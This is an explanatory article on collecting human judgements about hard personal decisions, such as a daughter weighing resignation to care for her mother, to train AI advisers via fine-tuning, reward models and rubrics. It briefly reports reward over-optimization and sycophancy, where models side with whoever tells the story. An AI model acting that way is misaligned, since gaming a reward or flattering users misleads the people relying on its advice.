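# Collecting human judgements about wise decisions to train AI advisers

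## What the training data is and why wise decisions are hard to label

An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends a course of action to a person, or helps them weigh one, and leaves the decision to them. Most AI advisers are large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Their first round of training uses enormous amounts of text and teaches them to continue it, which is different from answering well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later rounds of training, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which at this early stage continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, followed by a jumble of senators, calendar facts and plant breeders' rights.

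Developers turn such a model into an adviser by training it further on data that people make for the purpose. In mathematics or programming, the data can be a problem with a checkable answer. A decision about a marriage or a sick parent has no such answer, so developers who want good advice on it have to collect human judgements about what people would advise and why.

Suppose a 54-year-old woman asks an AI adviser whether she should leave her job to look after her mother, who is 79, has early dementia and lives alone two hours away. Her message is a case, meaning one described situation that calls for a decision. A judge is someone who gives a developer their judgement on a case. Machine-learning papers call this person an annotator, rater or labeler.

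A judge can supply several kinds of data. The shortest is a verdict, which gives only the conclusion, such as "don't resign yet." If the developer has four draft replies from a model, the judge can rank them. The judge can also write criteria, for instance that a good reply asks what the mother herself wants. A rationale gives the reasons behind the verdict, for example that a resignation is hard to undo and the mother can still manage with some help. Finally, the judge can write the full reply that the model should have given.

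### How a judgement gets into a model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model by imitation, so it needs the whole reply. The training algorithm takes the daughter's message and the reply the judge wrote, and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make each next word of that reply more probable. As Lambert explains, the update works on one small piece of text at a time and makes the model more likely to give one specific answer. The model gets no information about which other replies would have been nearly as good or which would have been awful.

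Comparisons carry that missing information. The developer shows judges two or more replies, asks which is better, and fits a reward model to their choices. A reward model is a second model that reads a case and a reply and returns one number, its prediction of how highly judges would rate the reply. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which takes the scores rA and rB of two replies and gives the probability that a judge prefers A:

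P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose reply A suggests a few months' leave before any resignation and scores 1.5, while reply B tells the daughter that a good child would resign and scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so the reward model predicts that a judge will choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. To fit the model to the judges' choices, the algorithm computes a loss for each choice, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Here the loss is about 0.31 if the judge picked A and 1.31 if the judge picked B. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make the average loss small. If seven judges in ten preferred A, the best-fitting difference in scores would be ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

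The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both still gives 73%. A reward model of this kind therefore has no built-in threshold for an adequate answer, and if both replies are bad, one still wins the comparison.

In reinforcement learning, the adviser model writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the adviser towards the kinds of replies that scored well. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used all of these steps at OpenAI to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers for a set of about 13,000 prompts and ranked answers for a set of 33,000. A contractor ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reinforcement learning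 then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters.

The reward model only approximates the judges, so an adviser trained hard enough against it drifts towards replies that score well without being good. Lambert calls this over-optimization. Ouyang and colleagues restrained it by penalizing their model for straying too far from the version that had learned by imitation.

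The reward can also come from a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer to one particular case. A model called a grader checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. A rubric for the daughter might give 1.0 for asking what the mother wants, 1.0 for saying plainly that the mother's needs will grow, 0.7 for mentioning leave or shorter hours, 0.9 for not assuming that duty settles the question, and 0.3 for naming a carers' organisation. A reply that asks what the mother wants, mentions leave and doesn't assume that duty settles the question, but meets no other criteria, earns 2.6 of 3.9 points, a reward of 0.67.

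Reinforcement learning works most easily where a program can check the answer, and no program can check an answer to the daughter's question. Rubrics matter here because they extend reinforcement learning to questions like hers. Research on this extension has grown quickly. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) covers work that trained models of 4 billion to 235 billion parameters on criteria written by experts.

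Gunjal and colleagues compared several kinds of training data on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate expert answers gave a score of 20.4%. Reinforcement learning on a grader's 1-to-10 ratings gave 23.9%, or 31.7% when the grader also had a reference answer. Using the physicians' rubrics instead gave 34.8%. Rubrics that a language model derived from reference answers did about as well, at 35.9%, but the score fell to 32.0% when the language model had no reference answers, so it still needed expert knowledge to write the best rubrics. These results are encouraging for training on criteria. However, HealthBench scores answers by rubric, which favours rubric training, and medicine has professional standards that a decision such as whether to resign lacks.

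### What makes a decision call for wisdom

An AI trained this way learns careless judgements as readily as considered ones, so a developer needs some idea of how to recognise a wise judgement.

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by psychologists and computer scientists, offers a working account of wisdom as a set of strategies for intractable problems, which calculation cannot settle. In some of these problems the values at stake are incommensurable: there is no common scale for comparing a career with a mother's last lucid years. Other choices are transformative, as when a year of caring changes what the daughter wants from life, and so how she would judge her choice. Under radical uncertainty, nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone put probabilities on them. The paper also lists situations that keep shifting, situations far outside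 past experience, chaotic situations in which small initial differences grow large, and problems that would take an infeasible amount of computation. The daughter's question has several of these features.

On this account, people handle such problems with object-level strategies, which produce a candidate answer. Many are rules of thumb, such as "prioritize family relationships". Others are stories about how things will unfold, or formal tools, which for the daughter might include a household budget. These strategies conflict: "look before you leap" favors a leave of absence, and "he who hesitates is lost" moving now, while her mother can still enjoy the company.

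Wisdom therefore also requires metacognitive skills, the skills of managing one's own thinking. People use them to find missing information, choose between conflicting strategies, and check that the result isn't absurd. A judge with intellectual humility would notice that they don't know how fast this illness is progressing, and might defer to the mother's doctor. Scenario flexibility means thinking through what happens if the mother stays stable for five years and what happens if she can't be alone by winter. Viewpoint balancing means giving weight to both the mother's interests and the daughter's, even where they conflict.

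Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that most psychological models of wisdom also put concern for others and the common good at the centre, and metacognition alone doesn't guarantee that. But their account matters for training data because ordinary training rewards a model for its outputs, and a judge can approve of an output for the wrong reasons. Johnson and colleagues expect a model trained this way to often reproduce a wise person's decisions without the skills that led to them, which it would need in a case unlike any it has seen. One remedy they suggest is to have the model state its strategy along with its answer, and to reward only the right combination of the two. A developer can't do that with labels that record only the decision, because "Don't resign yet" might come from careful thought about what can be undone, or from a judge who never advises anyone to resign.

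### Why ordinary labelling breaks down

Ordinary labelling assumes that each question has a correct answer, even if nobody has recorded it yet. If five people judge whether a photograph contains a bicycle, their majority vote is a good estimate because the photograph either contains one or doesn't. If five people all tell the daughter to keep her job, their agreement establishes only that they think she should.

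People who label training data don't always agree, even on everyday requests. The contractors for InstructGPT, whose prompts were mostly writing tasks, questions and brainstorming, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high. The researchers had also told them to skip any prompt where the task was very unclear. That rule is sensible for a general assistant, but it could exclude much of the useful data for training an adviser on hard decisions.

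Outcomes can't easily serve as labels, because they are known only years later and only for the path the daughter took. A sound decision can also end badly through bad luck. Judges who have to rate advice now can only guess at its effects, and the InstructGPT project had a mild version of this problem. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked contractors whether an output was potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output.

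The daughter's message also leaves out facts that affect a judgement, such as how much money she has, whether a brother lives nearby, and whether her mother wants her there. These missing facts are hidden context. Judges tend to fill such gaps from their own lives. If one judge tells her to resign and another tells her to stay, they seem to disagree about what children owe their parents, but they may only have imagined different circumstances. Ouyang and colleagues note a related gap in their own data, where the contractors had not written the prompts and could only infer what the users wanted. For this reason, Johnson and colleagues want any test of wisdom to describe its situations in nearly real-life detail.

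Even with all the missing facts, though, judges will still differ, because some believe that a daughter owes this care and others don't. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method instils the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not human values in any broader sense. To check how far the preferences carried over, they fitted reward models to some of the contractors. These models predicted the other contractors' choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the contractors they had learned from. The small drop is reassuring for a general assistant, but it is weaker evidence about contested moral questions, since all the contractors had passed the same screening test and controversial topics came up only occasionally.

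The standard Bradley–Terry model makes this worse. When judges split evenly between two replies, its best fit gives both the same score, as it would if every judge had found them equal and tossed a coin. The daughter might well want to know that thoughtful people divide sharply over her question, but the scores from a reward model fitted this way don't show that.

### Where the proposal comes from, and why it matters now

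In 2024, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, publicly raised the idea of deliberately building wisdom into AI through an essay competition with $25,000 in prizes. Cotton-Barratt, in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, loosely defined wisdom as thinking that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. A plan whose clever steps don't serve its purpose would be smart but not wise. He worried that AI might automate smart actions well before it could automate wise ones, just as people faced unfamiliar, high-stakes decisions about AI itself.

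AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* lists fourteen of the competition's 90 entries. Among them, Gabriel Recchia proposed building datasets for skills relevant to wisdom, Chris Leong examined training AI to imitate people considered wise, and Oscar Delaney argued that careful, checkable reasoning is a better aim than wisdom. Linh Chi Nguyen, who sat on the prize panel, liked the dataset idea but pointed out that Recchia had not analysed whether extra data helps with wisdom, and that success would depend on exactly what went into the data.

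On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave, around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, being honest and open, strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The company also retired most of its detailed style guidance. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI is exploring new training methods to teach these values, and that the company concedes its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

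Written principles can leave a model without enough guidance on difficult cases. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post, quotes a new passage on helping people reflect. Under this passage, a model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its forecast of what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. This applies to the daughter, who needs help thinking and has not asked anyone to choose for her. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they teach neither the reader nor the model what to do in difficult cases. Human judgements on such cases are one way to provide that guidance, if developers can collect them well.

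### From a case to an adviser

The work runs through nine stages. The order matters, because a later stage cannot recover what an earlier one failed to record.

1. Choose the cases. They can be real or invented, and someone has to settle how much to tell judges about the daughter's money and family.
2. Choose the judges, who might be dementia nurses, people who have cared for a parent, or a cross-section of the public.
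3. Decide what to ask them for: a verdict, a ranking of replies, or criteria.
4. Record how each judgement changes with time. A fast judgement comes within seconds; a slow judgement follows extended thought, research or discussion, and may reverse it.
5. Record the rationale, and any discussion between judges.
6. Measure how far the judges disagree, and find out whether they differ over facts, values or the reading of the case.
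7. Combine their judgements into something a training algorithm can use. Any rule for doing so is an aggregation.
8. Train the model, either towards one combined answer or to represent the several answers that judges gave.
9. Check whether people in the daughter's position get better advice as a result.

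## Choosing the cases

Developers can take cases from online forums or records of real decisions, or have professionals or a language model write them. Each source leaves something out or adds something false, and an adviser will learn that distortion along with the judgements.

### Forum posts

The best-studied source is r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with a verdict and their reasons. The verdict is usually that the poster is or isn't at fault, but it can also be that everyone is, that nobody is, or that more information is needed. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 369,161 posts and 11 million comments. About 24% of the posts concerned failing to do something another person expects within a relationship, which is what the daughter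 fears. Reddit's users are young (44% are between 18 and 29), but a sample of 510 people chosen to match the US census reported similar dilemmas.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, built the Moral Dilemma Dataset from 22,451 of the forum's posts from July to December 2024 and 684,360 direct replies. Earlier projects had typically kept only the majority or most popular verdict, but this dataset includes every commenter's verdict and rationale, so it shows whether commenters split 55–45 or 95–5.

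Language models are trained on a great deal of Reddit text, so they might repeat a verdict from it without judging the dilemma. To guard against this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's jargon. They then asked the same model three times whether the retelling came from the forum, and kept only the posts it never identified as coming from there. That left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma. However, the 7.2% of posts that remained are probably the least typical of the forum.

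Russo and colleagues also dropped every verdict except "at fault" and "not at fault". This removed only 1.4% of the verdicts, but those included the requests for more information. That is a serious loss for training an adviser, because the best first response to the daughter may well be a question.

A deeper problem is that the forum's users mostly assign blame for something already done, while the daughter wants to know what to do next. Advice forums are a closer match. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,728 posts from forums on careers, friendship, and men's and women's advice. Each post came with two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town, and the benefits and drawbacks of each.

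On any of these forums, judges hear only one side. They don't hear from the daughter's mother, or from a brother who thinks she exaggerates. Judges might try to imagine those views, but that probably won't be enough. *ASIDE* (2026), a paper on conflict between partners, cites 25 experiments in which people understood someone better when they got that person's own account, but not when they were told to imagine it.

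Models tend to accept the teller's version too. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, which on average cleared 42% of the posters whom the forum had blamed. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a failure in which a model is given each party's account of the same conflict and clears both of wrongdoing. A developer needs both accounts to catch this. For the running case, that means writing the mother's message as well as the daughter's, and checking that the advice to one is compatible with the advice to the other.

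Forum data also contain little information about the judges. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) found a self-reported age and gender for only 105,376 of the 2.4 million forum users in its data, about 4%.

### Cases that a model writes

A language model can produce cases cheaply and without exposing anyone's private life. For *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) gave GPT-4 an everyday action, such as eating food you dislike, and had it write a short background, a conflict and a question with two possible answers. GPT-4 then wrote an 80-word story about the bad consequences of each answer, and listed the people affected and the values at stake. The researchers started with over 50,000 such dilemmas, removed rare values, sorted the remaining dilemmas into 17 topics and sampled 80 from each, for a total of 1,360.

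GPT-4's tendencies shaped the dilemmas. Truthfulness made up more than half of the virtues in them. Self-expression and quality of life came up more often than religion, family and authority, so a developer looking for cases like the daughter's would start with too few.

Chiu and colleagues checked whether their dilemmas were realistic by taking 30 posts from r/AmITheAsshole and finding the three closest dilemmas in their dataset for each. They judged about half of these 90 matches to be similar. This is weak evidence of realism, since they were rating their own data and even the closest dilemmas were dissimilar about half the time. Chen and colleagues object more generally that model-written dilemmas may miss the trade-offs people actually face.

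### Professional cases and records of real decisions

Professionals who write cases have already separated the relevant facts from the rest, which a real user hasn't done. A dementia nurse writing up the daughter's case, for example, would know to mention whether the mother leaves the gas on and who can legally manage her money. An adviser trained only on such cases gets little practice at noticing what a message leaves out.

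Records of real decisions, such as a social worker's file, keep more of the messy detail. They also usually reveal how things turned out, which distorts judgement because people rate the quality of a decision by its result. Psychologists call this outcome bias. It is closely related to hindsight bias, the feeling that a known result was foreseeable all along.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated a classic experiment with 692 people. Everyone read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Depending on the version, either the man or his physician decided to go ahead. Some participants read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed, and all rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly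 correct).

When the physician had decided, the average rating was 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure; when the patient had decided, it was 1.76 and 0.90. The information available at the time of the decision was identical, so the outcome caused the difference between ratings after success and after failure. Even participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count showed the bias, so telling judges to ignore the outcome won't remove it. *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* also reports a large outcome bias in judgements of parents' choices.

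Suppose a file shows that the daughter kept her job and her mother broke a hip in a fall in January. Judges who read this will tend to rate the daughter's decision lower, even if the risk of a fall was small and she had arranged daily visits. The developer should therefore end the record at the moment of decision. This takes some care, because a note written in February may emphasize the loose stair carpet only because of the fall.

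A developer can also measure how much outcomes sway individual judges. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a procedure in which people rate ten decisions, then rate the same ten a week later with different outcomes. The inconsistency between a person's two sets of ratings measures the bias. Outcomes are still useful when there are many of them. For example, the results for several hundred families would be good evidence about how risky it is to leave someone with early dementia alone.

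### Cases that train particular skills

Gabriel Recchia, one of the prize winners in the 2024 competition on automating wisdom, suggests a different way to choose. In *Should we just be building more datasets?*, he proposes collecting data on separate skills that help people avoid large mistakes. He names four, each of which the daughter could use:

- **Detecting errors.** A relative tells her that everyone with early dementia needs full-time care within a year, which is false.
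- **Detecting misleading arguments.** Her brother lists every lapse their mother has had, all of them real, and leaves out that she manages well on most days.
- **Noticing that small errors have added up.** A budget for paid care multiplies hours per visit, visits per week, weeks per year and the hourly rate. If each figure is 10% too low, none looks wrong, but the total is 34% too low, since 0.9⁴ is about 0.66.
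- **Spotting harmful side effects.** Moving the mother into the daughter's flat would take her away from neighbours who know her and check on her.

Recchia points out that existing datasets that mark errors in step-by-step reasoning mainly cover mathematics and logic. He wants similar data from many fields, and experiments to test whether training in some fields improves error detection in others. For accumulated errors, he would collect flawed arguments that leading models accept, and devise a check for each that shows there is a problem but not where it is. In algebra, one can substitute the answer back into the equation. For the care budget, the daughter could compare the total with what another family paid. The model would then train on examples of such checks, including some in which the argument is sound and passes.

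He is less sure how to collect data on side effects. One idea is to use a set of detailed business plans with hidden harms. For example, a plan might involve buying a rare mineral that cancer treatments depend on, in a quantity that turns out to be close to the world's supply.

This proposal has an advantage over collecting verdicts, because a developer who plants an error in a budget knows the right answer. But the skills cover only part of the problem. An adviser could find every flaw in the daughter's plan and still not know how to weigh her career against her mother's last good years.

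In comments published by AI Impacts, Linh Chi Nguyen, one of the competition's judges, wrote that the original entry gave so little guidance on what to collect that anyone trying it would have to start almost from scratch. The final version adds ideas and a link to a dataset project of Recchia's own. It still doesn't establish that extra data improves wisdom, the other gap Nguyen had pointed out. Recchia suspects that extra data helps to some degree, and wants experiments to find out how much. He also worries that such data could make a model better at planning in general, which would be dangerous if the model or its operator had bad aims.

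### Easy and contested cases

Wherever the cases come from, the developer has to decide how many should be ones people agree on. Russo and colleagues divided their dilemmas into five bands of nearly equal size by the share of commenters who gave the more common verdict. Where over 90% agreed, models came close to the human split. Where people divided about evenly, GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. Much of this gap can be fixed. Prompting models with values drawn from human rationales reduced the average gap from 22 points, for a panel of several models, to 8.

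A model can therefore learn more from contested cases, but these cases also need more judges. If n people judge a case independently and a share p choose one side, the standard error of that share is √(p(1−p)/n). For an even split, it is about 9 percentage points with 32 judges and 22 points with five. Five judges are too few to reliably distinguish a divided public from a clear majority. Forum commenters also don't meet the independence assumption, since they can read earlier comments before writing their own.

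Some easy cases should stay in the set, because they expose careless judges and keep a model from learning that every question has two equally good sides. For example, the daughter might also ask whether she can lock her mother in the house while she is at work, and a balanced answer to that would be bad.

### How much to tell the judge

A case can look contested only because the judges imagined different facts. The thin version of the running case is the daughter's question as it first appeared, which gives little more than the two women's ages, the early dementia and the two-hour distance. A full version might read:

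> I'm 54 and I've done the accounts for a building firm for nineteen years. I have about a year's living costs saved and I'm still paying my mortgage. Mum is 79 and got her dementia diagnosis in March. She cooks and dresses herself, but she has left the gas on twice. Her doctor thinks she can live at home for another year if someone looks in every day. My brother is twenty minutes from her and has offered two evenings a week, though he's let her down before. My firm would give me six months' unpaid leave. Mum says she doesn't want me to give up my job for her. Should I give it up anyway?

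Many judges would advise this woman to take the leave before she considers resigning. Several facts missing from the thin version could reverse that advice:

| Missing fact | In the full version | A change that could favour resigning |
|---|---|---|
| How long the mother can live alone | About a year, with daily visits | A few weeks, with no good care nearby |
| Leave from work | Six months, unpaid | None |
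| Other family | A brother twenty minutes away | No one within reach |
| The mother's wishes | She wants her daughter to keep the job | She asks her daughter to come |
| Money | A year's savings and a mortgage | A paid-off house and a pension she can draw |

To find out which facts matter, the developer can change one at a time and show each version to different judges. With five facts, that takes six versions, including the original. But this method misses the effects of changing several facts together. Removing the leave may not change the advice while the brother is nearby, but removing both might. Testing every combination takes 2⁵, or 32, versions, which is practical only for a few important cases.

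Judges may still disagree after reading more about a case. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) adapted 100 of the DailyDilemmas and asked three people to choose an option, first from the dilemma alone and then after reading a bad consequence of each option. Agreement rose only from 0.32 to 0.36, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is modest evidence, because there were only three judges and a model invented the consequences, but it suggests that some disagreement comes from values and will remain however much background the judges are given. A full version of a case helps to isolate that disagreement. The thin version is still worth keeping, because real users often send messages like it and the adviser has to learn what to ask.

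The wording of a case can also change the verdicts models give. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, rewrote 2,939 posts from r/AmITheAsshole and gave them to four models. Small edits, such as changing a trivial detail, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as asking the same question again would. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's language, altered 24.3%.

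*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) split forum posts into facts that a simulated user revealed one by one, in a neutral, apologetic or defensive style. Models that took part in the conversation favoured the user more than models that only read the same evidence. A developer can use the same method to tell the daughter's case in several styles with identical facts, and train the adviser to give the same advice each time.

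### Two options or an open question

The daughter asks whether to resign, which suggests she must either resign or carry on as before. Many datasets also limit the choice to two options. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, tested what happens without that limit. They assembled 307 dilemmas, some based on film plots. Their dataset separates cases in which an AI advises a person from cases in which the AI itself must act, as does MoReBench, a test of moral reasoning.

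For 164 of the dilemmas, people with graduate training wrote two more options, a compromise and a reframed option. The compromise uses a concrete rule to keep an important aim from each side. For example, the daughter could take six months' leave and resign only if her mother can no longer spend a night alone by the end of it. The reframed option changes the question, for instance by bringing in someone it had left out. In the same case, the mother could decide now, while she is able to, who should care for her later.

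Five people then chose among the four options for each dilemma. In 60.4% of the dilemmas with human-written additions, the winning choice was one of the additions, most often the compromise. In those dilemmas, a dataset with only the original pair would have recorded a preference between two options that most of these people would rather have avoided. Compromise was much less popular where someone's safety was at stake, so an adviser shouldn't learn to recommend it every time.

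Models can help write the extra options. Evaluators preferred GPT-5's compromises in 58.0% of their head-to-head comparisons with those from other sources, while they preferred human-written compromises in 29.3% of theirs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 122B did better than GPT-5 on feasibility.

It is also risky to let models both write the options and choose among them, because they may favour options written by a model. People picked an added option about equally often whether a person or GPT-5 had written it, but 15 models picked human-written additions 41.0% of the time on average and GPT-5's 82.0% of the time. The two sets covered different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a developer would be wise to have people with experience of caring review the options before any judge sees them.

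### Cases on which the model is unsure

Judges' time is expensive, so a developer may want to spend it on the cases that the current model finds hardest. One way to find them is to put the same case to the model many times and see how much its answers vary. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did this 15 times per case for a sample of 200 cases, and calculated the normalised entropy:

NE = −(1 / ln K) × Σ pₖ ln pₖ

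Here K is the number of possible verdicts and pₖ is the share of answers that gave verdict k. The result is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over all the verdicts. Suppose a model can tell the daughter to resign, take leave or carry on working. If it recommends resigning in 2 of 15 attempts, taking leave in 8 and carrying on in 5, the entropy is 0.88. If it recommends leave in 14 attempts and resigning in one, the entropy is 0.22. The developer would send the first case to judges before the second.

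The measure picks out unstable judgements. Rewording changed a model's verdict more often on cases where the model was less consistent, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.71 for the four models. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva used the measure to explain instability, and didn't test whether training on the uncertain cases improves advice.

A more serious problem is that models can be consistent and wrong. GPT-4.1's answers rarely varied, with an average entropy of only 0.043. Russo and colleagues found that even the best models often gave a single verdict on the dilemmas that divided people most. Chen and colleagues found that three models consistently favoured exploration and growth over kindness and connection. A model with that leaning might tell the daughter to protect her career 15 times out of 15. Its entropy would be 0, so the case would never reach a judge. A developer who selects by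 uncertainty should therefore also send judges a random sample of the remaining cases, and follow up wherever their verdicts contradict the model's consistent answers.

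## Choosing whose judgements to collect

Once the daughter's case is ready, the developer needs people to judge it. They could be a cross-section of the public, professionals such as dementia nurses, people whom others consider wise, or families who have faced the same decision. These groups know different things, so an adviser's advice will depend on whose judgements it learns from.

### A cross-section of the public

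No qualification makes someone an authority on what a daughter owes her mother. If an AI adviser will serve millions of people with different values, it seems fair to train it on judgements from a sample that represents outlooks roughly in proportion to how common they are in the population.

PRISM is the most ambitious attempt to do this. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Most of them went on to talk to language models, holding 8,011 conversations between them with 21 models. Participants described their values, chose what to talk about, and rated up to four models' replies to their opening message on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, which preserves some of the context that other datasets lose. The British and American samples roughly match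 the census by age, ethnicity and gender.

The researchers used these two samples to simulate what happens when a small panel chooses a model for everyone. They drew a panel at random, found the model it rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model suited the whole population. Panels ranged from 10 to 100 people, and the smaller ones were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. In the American sample, panels of 100 men also chose worse models for the population than panels of 100 people drawn from everyone. Panels of 100 white people chose slightly better models for the population on average, but worse ones for people who weren't white, which a developer who looked only at the average would miss.

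No panel could have pleased everyone. When Americans compared replies from four models, they preferred the most popular model's reply at most 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

These ratings measure what people like, and Kirk and colleagues warn that people can like things that are bad for them. Someone who doesn't know how dementia progresses might prefer a cheerful reply that a nurse would recognise as dangerous. The ratings also came from English-speaking online workers, who were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

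### Professionals and the claim of moral expertise

Unlike most of the public, a dementia nurse has seen what followed many decisions like the daughter's. Forum AI's *When AI Needs Judgment, Not Just Data* argues that developers should replace crowds of contract workers with small networks of eminent experts whenever a task needs judgement. It argues, for example, that a junior psychologist doing side work will assess mental health guidance differently from a researcher who has studied adolescents for decades. That is plausible, but Forum AI sells access to such experts and offers no test of whether their judgements lead to better advice.

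The claim is easier to support for factual knowledge. It is less clear whether anyone has expertise in the moral part of a decision, such as weighing a career against a parent's needs. Professional philosophers are a natural group to test, since they study moral arguments for a living. Researchers can't mark the philosophers' verdicts right or wrong, so they check whether irrelevant details, such as the order in which the cases are presented, change the verdicts.

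*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) reports an experiment in which philosophers, other academics and non-academics read pairs of moral puzzles in different orders. In one pair, a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless a bystander acts. The bystander can flip a switch that sends it towards one person instead in one puzzle, and push someone into its path in the other. Among philosophers, 73% rated the two acts as equally good or bad when they read about the push first, but only 54% did when they read about the switch first. The order shifted this figure by 16 percentage points among other academics and 15 among non-academics.

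The order also affected whether philosophers later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. Of the philosophers who read about the switch first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who read about the push first.

A larger study was more likely to detect any effect of expertise. In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average if they read about it first and 4.2 if second. The difference is 0.62 standard deviations, and the order affected philosophers no less than the others.

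The study also tested framing, the effect of describing the same facts in different words. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. In scenarios of this kind, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when they read how many people would die, but 32% did when they read how many would be saved. The figures for the comparison group were 83% and 43%.

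Half the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long, but order and wording affected them just as much. Participants who knew the puzzles, already had a stable opinion or specialised in ethics were no less affected. But order did not again affect philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect, so the evidence that order changes their principles is much weaker than the evidence that it changes their verdicts.

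In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini responds to the 2012 study by pointing out that philosophers already know these puzzles. A philosopher with a settled view should remember it, so those whose judgements shifted probably had no settled view and wouldn't base a theory on their reaction. Rini also distinguishes having better intuitions from making better use of them. Philosophers may react as erratically as anyone else but rely only on what John Rawls called considered judgements, which are confident, stable over time, and about fairly easy cases from ordinary life.

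The 2015 results weaken the first part of this reply, because philosophers who said they had stable opinions shifted as much as the rest. The second part is still open, because nobody in these experiments had days to compare cases, discard a first reaction and defend what was left, as philosophers do in their work.

Another reply, from David Mandel, is that "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, which would make the change in answers reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman respond that, if so, the wording should have had as large an effect in the second scenario people read, but its effect there was smaller.

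*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a preregistered study by Horvath and Wiegmann, tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five biases. The biases affected both groups overall, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Philosophers seemed to resist one of the biases. In a story about diverting a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman, only laypeople answered differently depending on whether the question mentioned the five being saved or the fisherman being killed. Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledge that this result would not remain statistically significant after correcting for testing several effects at once.

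Personality can influence experts' judgements too. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, 2011) used a validated test to measure people's knowledge of the free will debate, and found that extraversion still influenced the judgements of those who knew the debate well.

Philosophical training seems to improve reasoning. In *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, Prinzing and Vazquez (2025) found that philosophy majors did better than all other majors on tests of verbal and logical reasoning, even after adjusting for their stronger starting abilities. But they note that their measures don't show whether graduates use these abilities for truth and justice or for personal gain.

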